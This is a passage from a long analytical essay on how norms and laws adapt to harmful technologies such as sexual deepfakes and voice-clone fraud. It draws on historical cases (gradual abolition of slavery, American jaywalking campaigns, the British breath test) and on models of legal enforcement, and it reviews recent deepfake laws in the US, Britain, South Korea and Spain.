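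An anonymous forum for sexual deepfakes has almost none of these features. Its members joined because they wanted the pictures, so nearly all of them start out resistant, and the simulations produced the smallest spillovers under that condition. A member who posts under a false name doesn't risk his standing with friends offline. Moderators can ban anyone who objects, whereas nobody in Centola's game could remove the confederates. Even if objectors made up a quarter of the accounts, the other members could move to another site. Outside condemnation might also unite the members. A campaign to persuade them seems much less promising than measures that make the pictures harder to produce or post.

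The same boy can belong to both groups. If his class turns against him, he might post his pictures on the forum instead, where strangers will praise them. This would spare the girl some harm, because fewer people who know her would see the pictures and treat her differently. But she would be less likely to discover them, and a school could wrongly take the lack of complaints to mean that the problem was solved.

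A school that asks for volunteers to campaign against deepfakes will mostly get pupils who would have objected anyway. Winning over the boys who share the pictures would help more, but they are probably the hardest to persuade. If the school has time to work closely with only a few pupils, it could choose them at random from every class, which would reach more friendship groups than a club of volunteers. A basic lesson for everyone would be sensible, since a school is small enough for that.

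The message also has to avoid setting groups against each other. In Desroches and colleagues' survey, people with views close to misogyny were more likely to find sexual deepfakes acceptable. If boys with such views see a campaign as girls and teachers attacking boys, sharing a fake could become a way of showing loyalty to other boys. A film in which members of the same football team argue over a picture might avoid this, because a boy could agree with the objector and still feel he was on the boys' side. The Sudanese films support this idea only indirectly, and a school would need to check whether pupils shared fewer pictures afterwards.

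A norm of checking for cloned voices should spread more easily. Few employees are attached to paying without checking, and it isn't part of anyone's identity. Once their manager has made clear that checking is welcome, their thresholds are probably low, so a few people who ring back could lead the rest of the office to do the same. The norm can spread even though the fraudsters won't change.

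## Slow transitions and who paid for them

An office can adopt a callback rule in one meeting, but larger changes have often taken decades, and the people harmed in the meantime rarely had much say over the pace. We can count some of them from records in three cases: the gradual end of slavery in Pennsylvania and the British colonies, the arrival of the car in American cities, and drink-driving in Britain. Slavery was a far graver wrong than anything else discussed here, and it didn't depend on a new technology. It is relevant because politicians argued openly about how fast to end it, and a few colonies ended it faster than the rest.

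### A law for children not yet born

On 1 March 1780, Pennsylvania passed the first American law to abolish slavery. People already enslaved there remained enslaved for life if their owners registered them by November. Children born to enslaved mothers after the act had to serve their mother's owner until age 28 before becoming free.

The first of these children could therefore leave in March 1808. A woman born in 1779 could spend her whole life in slavery, and a child she had at 40 might serve until 1847. According to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, the state had 3,737 people in slavery in 1790, 1,706 in 1800, 795 in 1810, 64 in 1840 and none by 1850. These figures probably leave out many of the children serving until 28, because the law no longer called them slaves.

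Most of the fall happened before any of those children reached 28, so the act's main provision can't explain it directly. Some owners freed people during their lifetimes or in their wills, the Pennsylvania Abolition Society bought people in order to free them, and other enslaved people escaped. The act may have encouraged owners to give up slavery by making clear that it had no future in the state, but the numbers don't show how much difference this made.

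The act's preamble expressed gratitude for deliverance from British tyranny and a wish to "extend a Portion of that freedom to others". In practice, the children's long service compensated owners. Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania* calls 28 years far too long and says masters profited too much, but otherwise considers the act mostly successful.

Going slowly also gave opponents time to try to reverse the change. In 1781 some members of the assembly tried to repeal the act and re-enslave people whom courts had freed because their owners had missed the registration deadline. Black Pennsylvanians petitioned and protested, and the attempt failed. Some owners near the borders with Delaware and Maryland kept illegally buying people from those states until the legislature tightened the law in 1788.

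### Apprenticeship in the British colonies

After persuading Parliament to ban the slave trade in 1807, British abolitionists waited, expecting conditions for slaves to improve and slavery to end gradually. The ban left about 700,000 people in slavery in the British West Indies. By 1823 the abolitionists had realised that conditions weren't improving, according to Baker's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024). Even then, their leader in the House of Commons, Thomas Fowell Buxton, hoped only to start a process that would end slavery "though not speedily". The foreign secretary, George Canning, said the timing had to be compatible with the well-being of the slaves, the safety of the colonies and the interests of private property.

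The pace picked up after 1830, as a new government took office and younger abolitionists began to demand immediate emancipation. Around Christmas 1831, some 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose against the planters, and reports of how brutally the authorities put down the revolt reached Parliament. At the 1832 election, voters elected more than 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition.

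The resulting act was still a compromise. It paid slave owners £20 million, equal to 40% of government spending in 1833, and paid the people they had enslaved nothing. On 1 August 1834 it freed children under six. Everyone older became an "apprentice" and had to work for their former owner without pay. Field workers were to remain apprentices until 1840 and everyone else until 1838. The act's fifth section limited the compulsory work of field apprentices to 45 hours a week.

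The preamble to the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) says that the colonies needed time to adapt their laws, and that provisions were needed for "promoting the Industry and securing the good Conduct" of the freed people. The government also wanted to keep the sugar estates supplied with workers, according to King's Collections' *The apprenticeship system*. Some of this is a reasonable argument for preparation, since a society that had run on slavery did need new courts, schools and poor relief. But the act put the burden of that preparation on the former slaves, through their labour, although the owners had done the wrong.

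The abolitionist pamphlet *First of August. Abolition of the Apprenticeship* (1838) cites official figures of about 770,000 people in slavery in July 1834. About 105,000 were children under six. Of the rest, about 139,000 were due for release from apprenticeship in 1838 and 527,000 in 1840. These totals include Antigua and Bermuda, which chose not to have apprenticeship. Excluding those two colonies, about 637,000 people became apprentices. Their four years of apprenticeship come to roughly 2.5 million years of forced labour, ignoring deaths and those who bought their release.

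As a new protection for apprentices in Jamaica, the British government paid about 60 magistrates to prevent owners from mistreating them. But apprentices who refused to work came before local magistrates, who were mostly planters and often sentenced them to flogging or the treadmill. An official inquiry into one Jamaican prison called its treadmill "an instrument of torture". Making Freedom's *African Apprentices* recounts that when workers in St Kitts resolved not to return to the plantations without pay, the authorities declared martial law and forced them back.

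### Why apprenticeship ended early

Campaigners in Britain used the inquiry's findings to demand an end to apprenticeship, and Parliament received hundreds of petitions. On 22 May 1838 the Commons voted for early abolition by a majority of three, but ministers soon got the decision reversed, arguing that the government had to keep its bargain with the colonists. The letters and speeches reprinted in the 1838 pamphlet show that in most of the Caribbean, the colonies' own assemblies ended apprenticeship, under heavy pressure from London, though some later accounts, such as Discovering Bristol's *The end of slavery*, credit Parliament.

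Montserrat's assembly was the first to abolish apprenticeship, the forced labour that had replaced slavery, in December 1837. Nevis and the Virgin Islands followed in April, St Vincent and St Kitts in May, and then Barbados. In Jamaica, the planters had resisted longest. In June the governor warned the assembly there that forced labour would be "in peril of constant comparison with other colonies made free". Three days after the assembly met, it voted for abolition, and no member spoke against it.

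This looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, in which each colony that gave up apprenticeship made it harder for the next to keep it. But all the assemblies faced the same campaign in Britain and a new law that gave London more control over them, so they might have acted at about the same time anyway. The original timetable was also flawed, because it would have freed house servants and craftsmen in August 1838 but kept field workers on the same estates apprenticed for two more years. Newsday's *A false promise of equality* (2021) argues that this would have risked an uprising.

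About half a million field apprentices were freed up to two years early, which spared them roughly a million years of forced labour in total. They were freed early because of pressure from campaigners and fear of what the apprentices themselves might do. The preparation that was supposed to justify the delay had not been going well, and Jamaica's governor said the system had "equally tormented the labourer, and disappointed the planter".

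### What happened where freedom came at once

Antigua is the best test of whether the delay was necessary, because it went straight from slavery to legal freedom in August 1834. Over the next five years, the island exported an average of 13,545 hogsheads of sugar a year, 11% more than in the last five years of slavery, despite two years of drought.

Antigua's owners had a reason to free people quickly that most others lacked. They calculated that paying daily wages was cheaper than feeding and housing apprentices, according to Discovering Bristol. Estates occupied nearly all the island's land, so freed people had few ways to earn a living except by working for their former owners. In AAIHS's *Making Freedom in Colonial Antigua*, the historian Natasha Lightfoot contrasts this with larger places such as Jamaica, where people could squat on land or buy it. Jamaican planters therefore had more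 cause to fear losing their workers. Antigua's exports show that free people would grow sugar where they had little alternative, but not that sugar estates everywhere would have done as well.

Legal freedom was also incomplete. Within months, Antigua's legislature passed a Contract Act that required anyone living on an estate to work there. Lightfoot says this was in effect an attempt to apprentice people after they had been freed. Wages fell over the following decades, and versions of the act lasted for about a century. Still, freed people could marry, worship, spend their money and move about in ways that owners had previously controlled, while apprentices elsewhere waited four more years for full legal freedom. This evidence suggests that going slowly did little for the people Canning had said it would benefit.

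### How American pedestrians lost the street

In 1910 most Americans thought of a city street as a place where anyone could walk, sell goods or let children play. A driver who went faster than a horse was responsible for whatever happened. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how this changed within about twenty years. A car used as its makers intended broke the existing norm, so either drivers would have to slow down or everyone else would have to get out of the way.

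At first the law favoured pedestrians. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour. In 1913 a Chicago judge ruled that the streets belonged to the city and "not to the automobilists", and juries usually made drivers pay. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

Norton estimates that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Parades included cars decorated as demons, and cities put up monuments to dead children. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour.

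Car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called themselves motordom, saw that such a device would remove much of the reason to buy a car. They paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and Cincinnati's voters rejected it by seven to one. Afterwards, the industry tried to change what people thought a street was for.

One of the auto industry's tools was the word "jaywalker". A jay was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too foolish to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that they were jaywalking. In San Francisco, safety campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms in the street and lectured them before a crowd. In a New York parade, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown who was playing a jaywalker. The industry's trade association also offered newspapers free statistics on who was to blame for accidents, based on forms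 that reporters filled in about each one. Its spokesman had announced before the first forms came in that most accidents were the pedestrian's fault.

Los Angeles combined publicity with law. A new traffic code took effect in January 1925, with fines for pedestrians who crossed outside the crosswalks downtown. The local motoring club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while the club explained the rules on the radio. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of arresting them. The club's organiser said ridicule by fellow citizens was far more effective than any other method. Other cities copied the code, and by 1930 most people agreed that a pedestrian who got in the way of cars was a jaywalker.

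Norms had therefore adapted to the car quite fast, by moving the duty of care from drivers to pedestrians. Some of those who helped, including the Boy Scouts and many teachers, were presumably trying to save lives, and the new rule may well have saved children who would otherwise have run into traffic. But children also lost the use of the street, which casualty counts don't include. Bernardi and colleagues partly credit more careful pedestrians for the later fall in British deaths, and Norton's history gives us reason to ask how much of that care consisted of staying away from the street.

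### Did the industry do it?

Other historians think the industry mattered less. Scott Bottles, who studied Los Angeles, concluded that the public had chosen cars over public transport. Clay McShane emphasised an elite of city planners and motoring groups who wanted to rebuild cities around the car. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton answers that the change was neither a natural evolution nor "the choice of a democratic majority". A reviewer on the blog Automobile and American Life (2009) was convinced by the argument that interest groups decided how people would use the car.

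Some of Norton's own evidence suggests that campaigning does not fully explain the new rules. Advertising alone seems unlikely to have produced the seven-to-one majority in Cincinnati, though a well-funded campaign can win a close vote. The organiser in Los Angeles admitted that selling the new rules to people who were already "motor-minded" was not very hard. Norton also accepts that friendly newspaper coverage there may have reflected readers' views as well as advertisers' influence. Pedestrian rules also predated the campaign. Boston and Minneapolis had them by 1910 but barely enforced them, while Kansas City enforced a ban on jaywalking from 1912, as Norton told Hill (2025) in *walk dont walk actually just dont walk*.

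People also learned to keep out of the way because cars were dangerous. Parents who believed that their children had every right to play in the street still told them to look both ways. In Bicchieri's terms, the danger was probably enough to change what people expected others to do, while the campaign changed what they thought others ought to do. Without the campaign, pedestrians might have retreated to the pavement but kept blaming drivers, and cities might then have kept lower speed limits for longer. Nobody can test this, but the evidence supports it better than the stronger claim that the industry invented the modern street.

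### From careful people to safer cars

Making pedestrians responsible did not end the deaths. These are rounded figures from American government statistics:

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,000 | 24 |
| 1930 | 31,000 | 15 |
| 1950 | 33,000 | 7 |
| 1970 | 53,000 | 4.7 |
| 1990 | 45,000 | 2.1 |
| 2010 | 33,000 | 1.1 |

Driving became much safer per mile, but until the 1970s people drove so many more miles that yearly deaths mostly rose. In 1970, someone looking only at the death rate per mile would have thought the country had been adapting well for fifty years. The jaywalking campaign may have helped lower the rate during the 1920s, but so may better roads, more experienced drivers and a growing share of travel outside cities.

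For decades, official road safety efforts focused on how drivers and pedestrians behaved. In 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of neglecting safety, Congress empowered the federal government to set design standards for cars. Seat belts, steering columns that collapse in a crash and safer roads then prevented deaths even when people made mistakes. Yearly deaths began to fall in the 1970s, although Americans kept driving more. Lower speed limits, better emergency care and measures against drunk driving also helped.

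Safer car design did less for pedestrians, the people most harmed by the arrival of the car, than for the people inside. Most of the early standards protected occupants. Pedestrian deaths fell too, to about 4,100 in 2009, but they had risen above 7,500 by 2022.

### The breath test

In its campaign against drink-driving, Britain asked the people causing the danger to change. Driving while unfit through drink was already an offence, but police had to prove the driver was unfit. The Road Safety Act 1967 set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and police began using roadside breath tests that October. Drivers over the limit normally lost their licence for at least a year.

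The sociologist H. Laurence Ross compared casualties at different times of the week. On weekend nights, when many people drove home from pubs, deaths and serious injuries fell by about two-thirds as soon as the tests began. They did not fall in the same way during commuting hours, when few drivers had been drinking, so the weather or safer cars are unlikely to have caused the fall.

Much of the effect disappeared within a few years. Ross thought that the publicity had led drivers to overestimate their chance of being tested, and that they gradually learned how small it was. In 1975 police in Cheshire started testing every driver who had an accident or committed a moving traffic offence during drinking hours. Serious crashes at those hours fell again while the operation lasted. Exposure worked against the law here, because drivers learned from experience that they could probably get away with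 drink-driving.

Attitudes changed more slowly. In 1979 about half of male drivers admitted to drink-driving every week, according to figures that the government's road safety campaign later publicised. In 2014 about nine in ten people told the campaign that drink-driving was unacceptable and that they would feel ashamed if police caught them. Deaths in drink-drive accidents fell by about 85%, from about 1,600 in 1979 to about 240 in 2010. Road deaths of all kinds fell by about 70% over that period, so safer cars and roads must explain a lot of the drop, but the larger fall in drink-drive deaths suggests that something specific to drink-driving also changed.

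The law clearly came before the widespread norm. If half of male drivers were still drink-driving every week twelve years after the act, most of their friends can't have thought it disgraceful. It is harder to say whether the law caused the norm. Repeated advertising, more testing and younger drivers who had never known roads without the breath test could all have contributed. The order of events shows that a government can reduce the harm from a behaviour before people condemn it, provided it keeps enforcing the law until they do.

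### Faster tools and hidden victims

Slave owners in Pennsylvania and the Caribbean, and later the car industry, had organisations, money and allies in the legislature. The people they harmed had far less of each, and in both cases the settlement protected the stronger side first. A company that sells a nudify app is in a weaker position, because few politicians want to defend it in public. Responsibility for preventing harm could still shift to the girls in the pictures, even if nobody plans it. Well-meaning schools could cause this just by telling pupils to lock their accounts, much as a teacher in 1925 told pupils to stay out of the road.

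A survey that only counted victims would not detect such a shift. Researchers could also ask how many girls have removed photographs or stopped posting because of deepfakes, and count this as part of the transition harm. They could ask respondents who was at fault in a case where the victim had posted a picture in a swimsuit. The car industry's accident service shows the risk of leaving such questions to companies with an interest in the answers.

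AI tools spread much faster than cars did. Cars filled city streets over about two decades, and a city could set speed limits while cars were still few. A nudify app can become popular within weeks of its launch. Los Angeles took a few weeks to explain its new rules, but a school is unlikely to have even that long unless it starts explaining its own before the first case.

Victims of sexual deepfakes are also harder to see than children killed by cars. Those deaths happened in public, and even so the anger they caused didn't produce speed governors. Someone shown in a deepfake may never learn of it, and those who do may keep quiet because publicity would lead more people to look for the picture. There is therefore likely to be less public anger than the harm warrants, and a government that waits for it before acting could wait a long time.

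Offenders can also hide more easily. Colonial registers listed who held whom in slavery, cars have number plates, and the breath test gave police a measurement where they had once had to argue that a driver seemed drunk. In Thibodaux the deputy found nothing because the app had already deleted the images. If nobody can find the evidence that a law against deepfakes depends on, the law may stop deterring people, as the breath test did in the early 1970s when drivers found out how rarely police used it.

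With cloned voices, it is reasonable to shift some of the duty of care to employees. Calling back to check a request takes a minute, and an employee who does so gives up far less than a child who can no longer play outside. But an employer who made deceived employees repay the money would give staff a reason to hide mistakes, and fraud is harder to stop when nobody reports it promptly.

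## How law changes a norm and when it backfires

The breath test deterred British drivers only while they expected police to use it. Most lawyers and members of the public think of law as this kind of threat, according to *Expressive law and social norms* (Nadler, 2024). But a law against sexual deepfakes could also strengthen the norm against making them, even if nobody is punished. A boy who hears that the legislature has condemned such pictures may conclude that more people disapprove of them than he had thought. And if a friend asks him to make one, he can say he doesn't want a criminal record. Barring duelists from public office gave gentlemen a similar excuse to decline a duel without seeming afraid.

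A law can have any of these effects without the others. Deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught. Public condemnation can work even where police never find the evidence, but only if people hear about it. The excuse works if the boy's friends believe there is some risk, whether or not there is.

Legislators shouldn't assume that people will hear about a new law. Nadler writes that most people don't know what the criminal law says and think it matches their own moral views. A boy who considers a fake nude a harmless joke will probably think making one is legal.

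### What a court ruling changed

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry in every state. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) surveyed 1,063 people in five waves over five months around the ruling. Participants' own opinions of gay marriage did not change during that time, but right after the ruling they thought other people supported it more. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that this happened among both liberals and conservatives.

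A shift in expectations like this can be enough to change a social norm, though the surveys didn't measure whether anyone treated gay couples better. In an experiment by Tankard and Paluck, people who learned that a favourable ruling was likely also became more supportive themselves, so a ruling may sometimes change private opinions too. But the marriage ruling was front-page news, whereas few teenagers are likely to have heard of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which made creating a sexual deepfake an offence in Britain.

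The response to a law may also depend on who makes it. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in the U.S* describes research by Eric Hehman and colleagues on attitudes before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage. In states that passed legalisation themselves, anti-gay bias then fell about twice as fast as before. In the 15 states that hadn't, bias rose immediately after the Supreme Court's ruling. Those states were probably already more hostile, so the comparison can't prove that people were reacting to an outside authority. But the rise in bias is compatible with Tankard and Paluck's result, because people can recognise that the country's attitudes have changed and resent the change.

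Over a longer period, law may also change private opinions. American courts began to treat sexual harassment as a form of discrimination several decades ago. In 2013 Iowa's highest court held that a dentist had not broken the law by firing an assistant because he found her too attractive, and the decision caused an outcry. Even the right-leaning Chicago Tribune published a critical article about the case. Bilz and Nadler, in *The Oxford Handbook of Behavioral Economics and the Law*, doubt that it would have done so in the 1970s. They write that the law "arguably" caused the change, but the women's movement was influencing judges and the public at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the law added.

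### Penalties that juries won't impose

A harsh law can leave a norm untouched, as the legal scholar Dan Kahan argued in *Gentle Nudges vs. Hard Shoves* (2000). Police officers, prosecutors and jurors share their society's norms. They feel a duty to apply the law, but they also dislike condemning someone more severely than seems fair. If a law is much harsher than they think an act deserves, they find reasons not to arrest, charge or convict. Other people see the act go unpunished and conclude that it can't be very serious. If the law is only slightly harsher than they think fair, most officials and jurors apply it. The public then gets used to seeing the act punished, and the legislature can raise the penalty later.

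The Crest survey in England and Wales suggests how much this could matter for sexual deepfakes. NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) reports that 13% of respondents thought it should be both legally and morally acceptable to make an intimate deepfake of a partner and share it with other people after an argument. If twelve jurors were a random sample of the survey's respondents, there would be about an 81% chance that at least one held this view and about a 20% chance that three or more did. Three would be enough to prevent the ten-to-two majority that a court in England and Wales can accept.

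These percentages are probably too pessimistic. A survey respondent might well convict after hearing the victim speak, and magistrates hear many such cases without a jury. The larger problem may come earlier, when a police officer or head teacher decides whether to pursue a complaint.

Overreach can also damage respect for other laws. Nadler's *Flouting the Law* describes experiments in which people who thought a particular law or legal outcome was unjust became more willing to break unrelated laws, such as those on traffic and petty theft. As mock jurors, they were also more willing to acquit even when the law called for a conviction. Most adults condemn sexual deepfakes, so few would think a ban on sharing them unjust, but more might think it unjust to imprison a 13-year-old for breaking it.

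### When offenders can't report each other

Police rarely see a picture that one pupil shows another, so they depend on somebody reporting it. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) models this dependence. In the model, people choose how far to go in some harmful behaviour and then meet a partner who sees what they have done. The partner can report them, but only if the partner is obeying the law, because an investigation would expose both of them. When a law forbids what many people already do, few can report anyone, so breaking the law becomes safer and more people break it.

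Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. In a year group of 100 pupils, ten share fake nudes, 40 only look at them and 50 do neither. Sharing is worth 8 points to those who do it, and looking is worth 6 to those who only look. The penalty for breaking the law is 10. One randomly chosen pupil notices each offence and reports it unless that pupil is breaking the law too. Suppose that the legislature chooses between a mild law, which bans sharing, and a strict one, which also bans looking:

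| | Mild law | Strict law |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils able to report when the law begins | 90 | 50 |
| Expected penalty for an offence | 9 | 5 |
| Pupils who go on sharing | 0 | 10 |
| Pupils who go on looking | 0, once nobody shares | 40 |

Under the mild law, the expected penalty of 9 exceeds the 8 points that sharing is worth, so the ten pupils stop, and the others have nothing new to look at. Under the strict law, the expected penalty is only 5, so everybody carries on. The strict law, which bans more, therefore produces less compliance even with the part it shares with the mild law.

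The strict law would work if everybody obeyed it on the first day. All 100 pupils could then report an offence, so the expected penalty would be 10 and nobody would start offending. A legislature could achieve this in two steps, by banning sharing first and banning looking later, when little was still being shared. Acemoglu and Jackson prove a similar result for their own model. If a strict law is introduced without warning, everybody breaks it at first and some people continue to break it, but tightening the law in small steps can lead to the same strict law with everybody obeying. The proof applies when people care mostly about matching each other and the authorities seldom detect offences themselves.

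A heavier penalty has an uncertain effect. If the strict law's penalty doubled to 20, the expected penalty would rise to 10, and everybody would stop. But if the heavier penalty made half of the law-abiding pupils unwilling to report a classmate, as one might expect from Kahan's argument, the expected penalty would fall back to 5. It would be safer to keep the penalty at 10 and promise not to punish a pupil who has looked at a picture and then reports it. Then 90 pupils could report, and the expected penalty would be 9.

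A law against one behaviour can also discourage people from reporting another. Acemoglu and Jackson suggest that very strict laws against minor drug offences can make people unwilling to help the police with serious crime. In some places, a teenager who takes a nude photograph of herself has technically committed a child pornography offence. If she sent one to a boyfriend who later makes a deepfake of her, she may be afraid to report him to the police.

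A ban on making or sharing sexual deepfakes is fairly close to how most adults already behave, since about 3% of Umbach's respondents admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. A ban on viewing them is further from current behaviour, because 29% of the men had deliberately looked at such images. But the example leaves out victims, who can report an offence whatever viewers do. Other people are least likely to report offences where offenders mainly interact with each other. Acemoglu and Jackson give duelling and smuggling as cases, and an anonymous forum for sexual deepfakes is another.

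A law can also succeed when it conflicts sharply with local norms. Acemoglu and Jackson mention American civil rights laws, which changed behaviour and norms in the South even though racism was widespread and open there in the 1950s. The case fits the model better than it might seem to, because the federal government didn't leave enforcement to white Southerners.

### How quickly authority works

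The spelling and word changes that Amato and colleagues tracked give a rough idea of how much faster a change can be with an authority behind it. The values they fitted to their model imply roughly these times for a new form to rise from 50% to 80% of uses:

| Source of the change | Forms | Time from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Royal Spanish Academy | 23 Spanish spellings | 4 years |
| American dictionaries | 900 American spellings | 70 years |
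| No institution | Accent on the Spanish adverb for "only" | 50 years |
| No institution | One past-tense ending on 1,571 Spanish verbs | 180 years |

Change through dictionaries was no faster than the fastest unregulated change. The two unregulated changes differed in speed mainly because of writers who used the new form regardless of what others did. They made up about 2% of writers for the adverb and 0.5% for the verb ending. If nobody in authority acts, the speed of change therefore depends heavily on a very small group.

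Holdouts limit what an authority can achieve. In the Academy's model, 0.6% of writers keep using the old spelling, which is enough to prevent the new one from rising above about 97% of uses. Holdouts who use an obsolete spelling do no harm, but 3% of a school's pupils could make fake nudes of all the others.

The Academy mostly endorsed spellings that were already spreading, so its reforms were closer to Kahan's gentle nudge than to a hard shove. They provide little evidence of how fast an official rule can start a change.

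### The American, British and South Korean laws

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The Act covers a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture. So it probably would not cover the crude edit of the Australian school captain, although the edit did her a lot of harm.

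James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty in April 2026 and is believed to be the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had harassed several victims with threats and with real and AI-generated images. He also posted AI-generated pictures of boys from his community to a child abuse website. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. That sentence also covers cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act itself allows at most three years for publishing a forgery. A boy who shares a fake image to amuse a group chat probably won't think his behavior resembles Strahler's.

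Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warn that such prosecutions are getting harder. But authorities can also act against websites. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized several that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this requirement, sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the requirement took effect (Newsroom America, 2026). By September the agency had published guidance for victims whose requests had been ignored, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026). Nobody seems to have published an estimate of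 the Act's effect on the number of sexual deepfakes or the harm they do.

Britain has moved in stages, roughly as Acemoglu and Jackson would recommend. The Online Safety Act 2023 dealt with sharing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. According to The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn*, the government announced at the start of 2026 that it would bring the creation offence into force, and it was planning to ban dedicated nudification tools through its Crime and Policing Bill. The later measures are too recent to have shown much effect.

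The offence of requesting a deepfake could be especially useful as an excuse for saying no. A boy who has a nudify app can tell a friend who asks him to use it that they could both get into trouble. But this works only if he has heard of the offence.

South Korea went further in September 2024, when it made possessing, buying, storing or viewing a sexual deepfake punishable by up to three years in prison. Police recorded 180 sexual deepfake cases in 2023, about 1,200 in 2024 (297 of them in the first seven months), and about 1,550 in the year to October 2025. The monthly average rose from about 42 in the first seven months of 2024 to about 180 in the last five, then fell to around 130.

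### More reports or more offences

Much of the rise in the Korean figures probably came from increased reporting, though it could also mean that the law failed. The rise began in late August 2024, a month before the legislature passed the law, when news spread that Telegram groups were sharing fakes of pupils and students from hundreds of schools. Victims learned that others had been through the same thing, and police launched a crackdown. The law then made possession and viewing offences, which gave police more crimes to record. The monthly average was lower afterwards, which may have been because the law deterred people or because most of the older complaints had already reached the police.

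Police figures are roughly the number of offences multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose there are 10,000 offences a year and victims report 4% of them, so police record 400 cases. If a law cuts offences by a quarter but leads victims to report 12%, police record 900 cases, more than twice as many, even though the law is working.

The NPCC, which represents Britain's police chiefs, reports that only 4% of people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, had also reported it to the police. People who contact a helpline may not be typical victims. Still, when reporting is this low, a modest change in victims' confidence could affect the number of police reports more than almost any change in offending.

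Yearly surveys of victims would be a better guide to offending than police reports. Police could also publish the date each image was made alongside the date it was reported, so that a rush of complaints about old images would not look like a rise in offending. If the share of helpline users who went to the police rose while victimisation in the surveys fell, that would be good evidence that a law was working.

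### Fifteen minors in Almendralejo

Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are children. About 80% of the suspects Korean police caught in 2024 were teenagers. The Christian Institute describes a poll of 4,300 secondary school teachers in England in which about one in ten knew of pupils making sexually explicit deepfake videos in the previous school year. Some of the children involved were 11 or younger.

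In the Almendralejo case, the court sentenced fifteen minors to a year of supervised release, which included education about relationships, the responsible use of technology, and equality between the sexes. AIthropology Lab recounts that mothers in the town reported the pictures in September 2023 and that the judgment became public the following July. The sentence followed an agreed plea. The girls' families accepted it because it spared their daughters a trial, according to the association that advised them.

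That reason counts against very harsh penalties for children. A boy who faces years in custody has more to gain from contesting the charge, and the girl may then have to describe the pictures in court. Teachers and classmates may also hesitate to report him. The Spanish sentence was mild enough to avoid much of this, and the offences, which included child pornography, still made clear that the pictures were a serious matter in law. Some victims might reasonably think a year of supervision is too little, and the families may have accepted the plea without thinking it was enough.

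The process still took about ten months, most of a school year for a girl who sees the same classmates every day. It also couldn't reach children under 14, because Spanish criminal law doesn't apply to them. And courts could not treat every case this way. UNICEF and its partners estimate that in a single year, people turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in eleven countries into sexual images. Punishing a few children would have to work mostly through what other children learned about it.

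The published accounts of the Almendralejo case don't establish whether the fifteen reoffended or whether other pupils in the town changed their behaviour. A later survey of 2,220 pupils in Almería, in another region of southern Spain, found that 1.4% of those from families of Spanish origin and 3.5% of those from families of Moroccan origin had been victims of manipulated sexual images. The researchers asked only once, so these figures could serve as a baseline but can't show a trend. A court that wanted to know whether its sentence worked could ask researchers to survey the offenders' schools before and after the judgment.

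### Legal risk and reputation in politics

There is some evidence that legal risk affects people who make fabricated political videos. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. Those in Taiwan were mostly fact-checkers, journalists and others who fight disinformation, while those in India also included political consultants, influencers and advertisers who made AI content. Deceptive deepfakes were fairly rare, although many people had expected many more. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with a label, a watermark or a cartoonish style, or used it to praise a candidate instead of attacking one. They did this partly to reduce their legal and reputational risks.

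This is some evidence for deterrence, but it comes only from what creators said about their own work. Those who had deceived voters had good reason not to volunteer for an interview, although the researchers paid participants in India between $100 and $400. The interviews also can't separate fear of the law from fear of losing clients. Consultants who need work at the next election have a reputation to protect, unlike people posting from abroad under false names. Daepp and colleagues also found that AI helped people spread large amounts of varied text in several languages, and that existing social pressures did little to restrain this.

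Making the use of AI obvious removes most of the problem with deceptive videos, but not with sexual images. Kugler and Pace found that people thought a pornographic deepfake was just as wrong when it carried a label. If a law punished only deception, makers could learn to add a label and carry on. Laws on sexual deepfakes therefore need to depend on whether the person shown consented.

### Free speech

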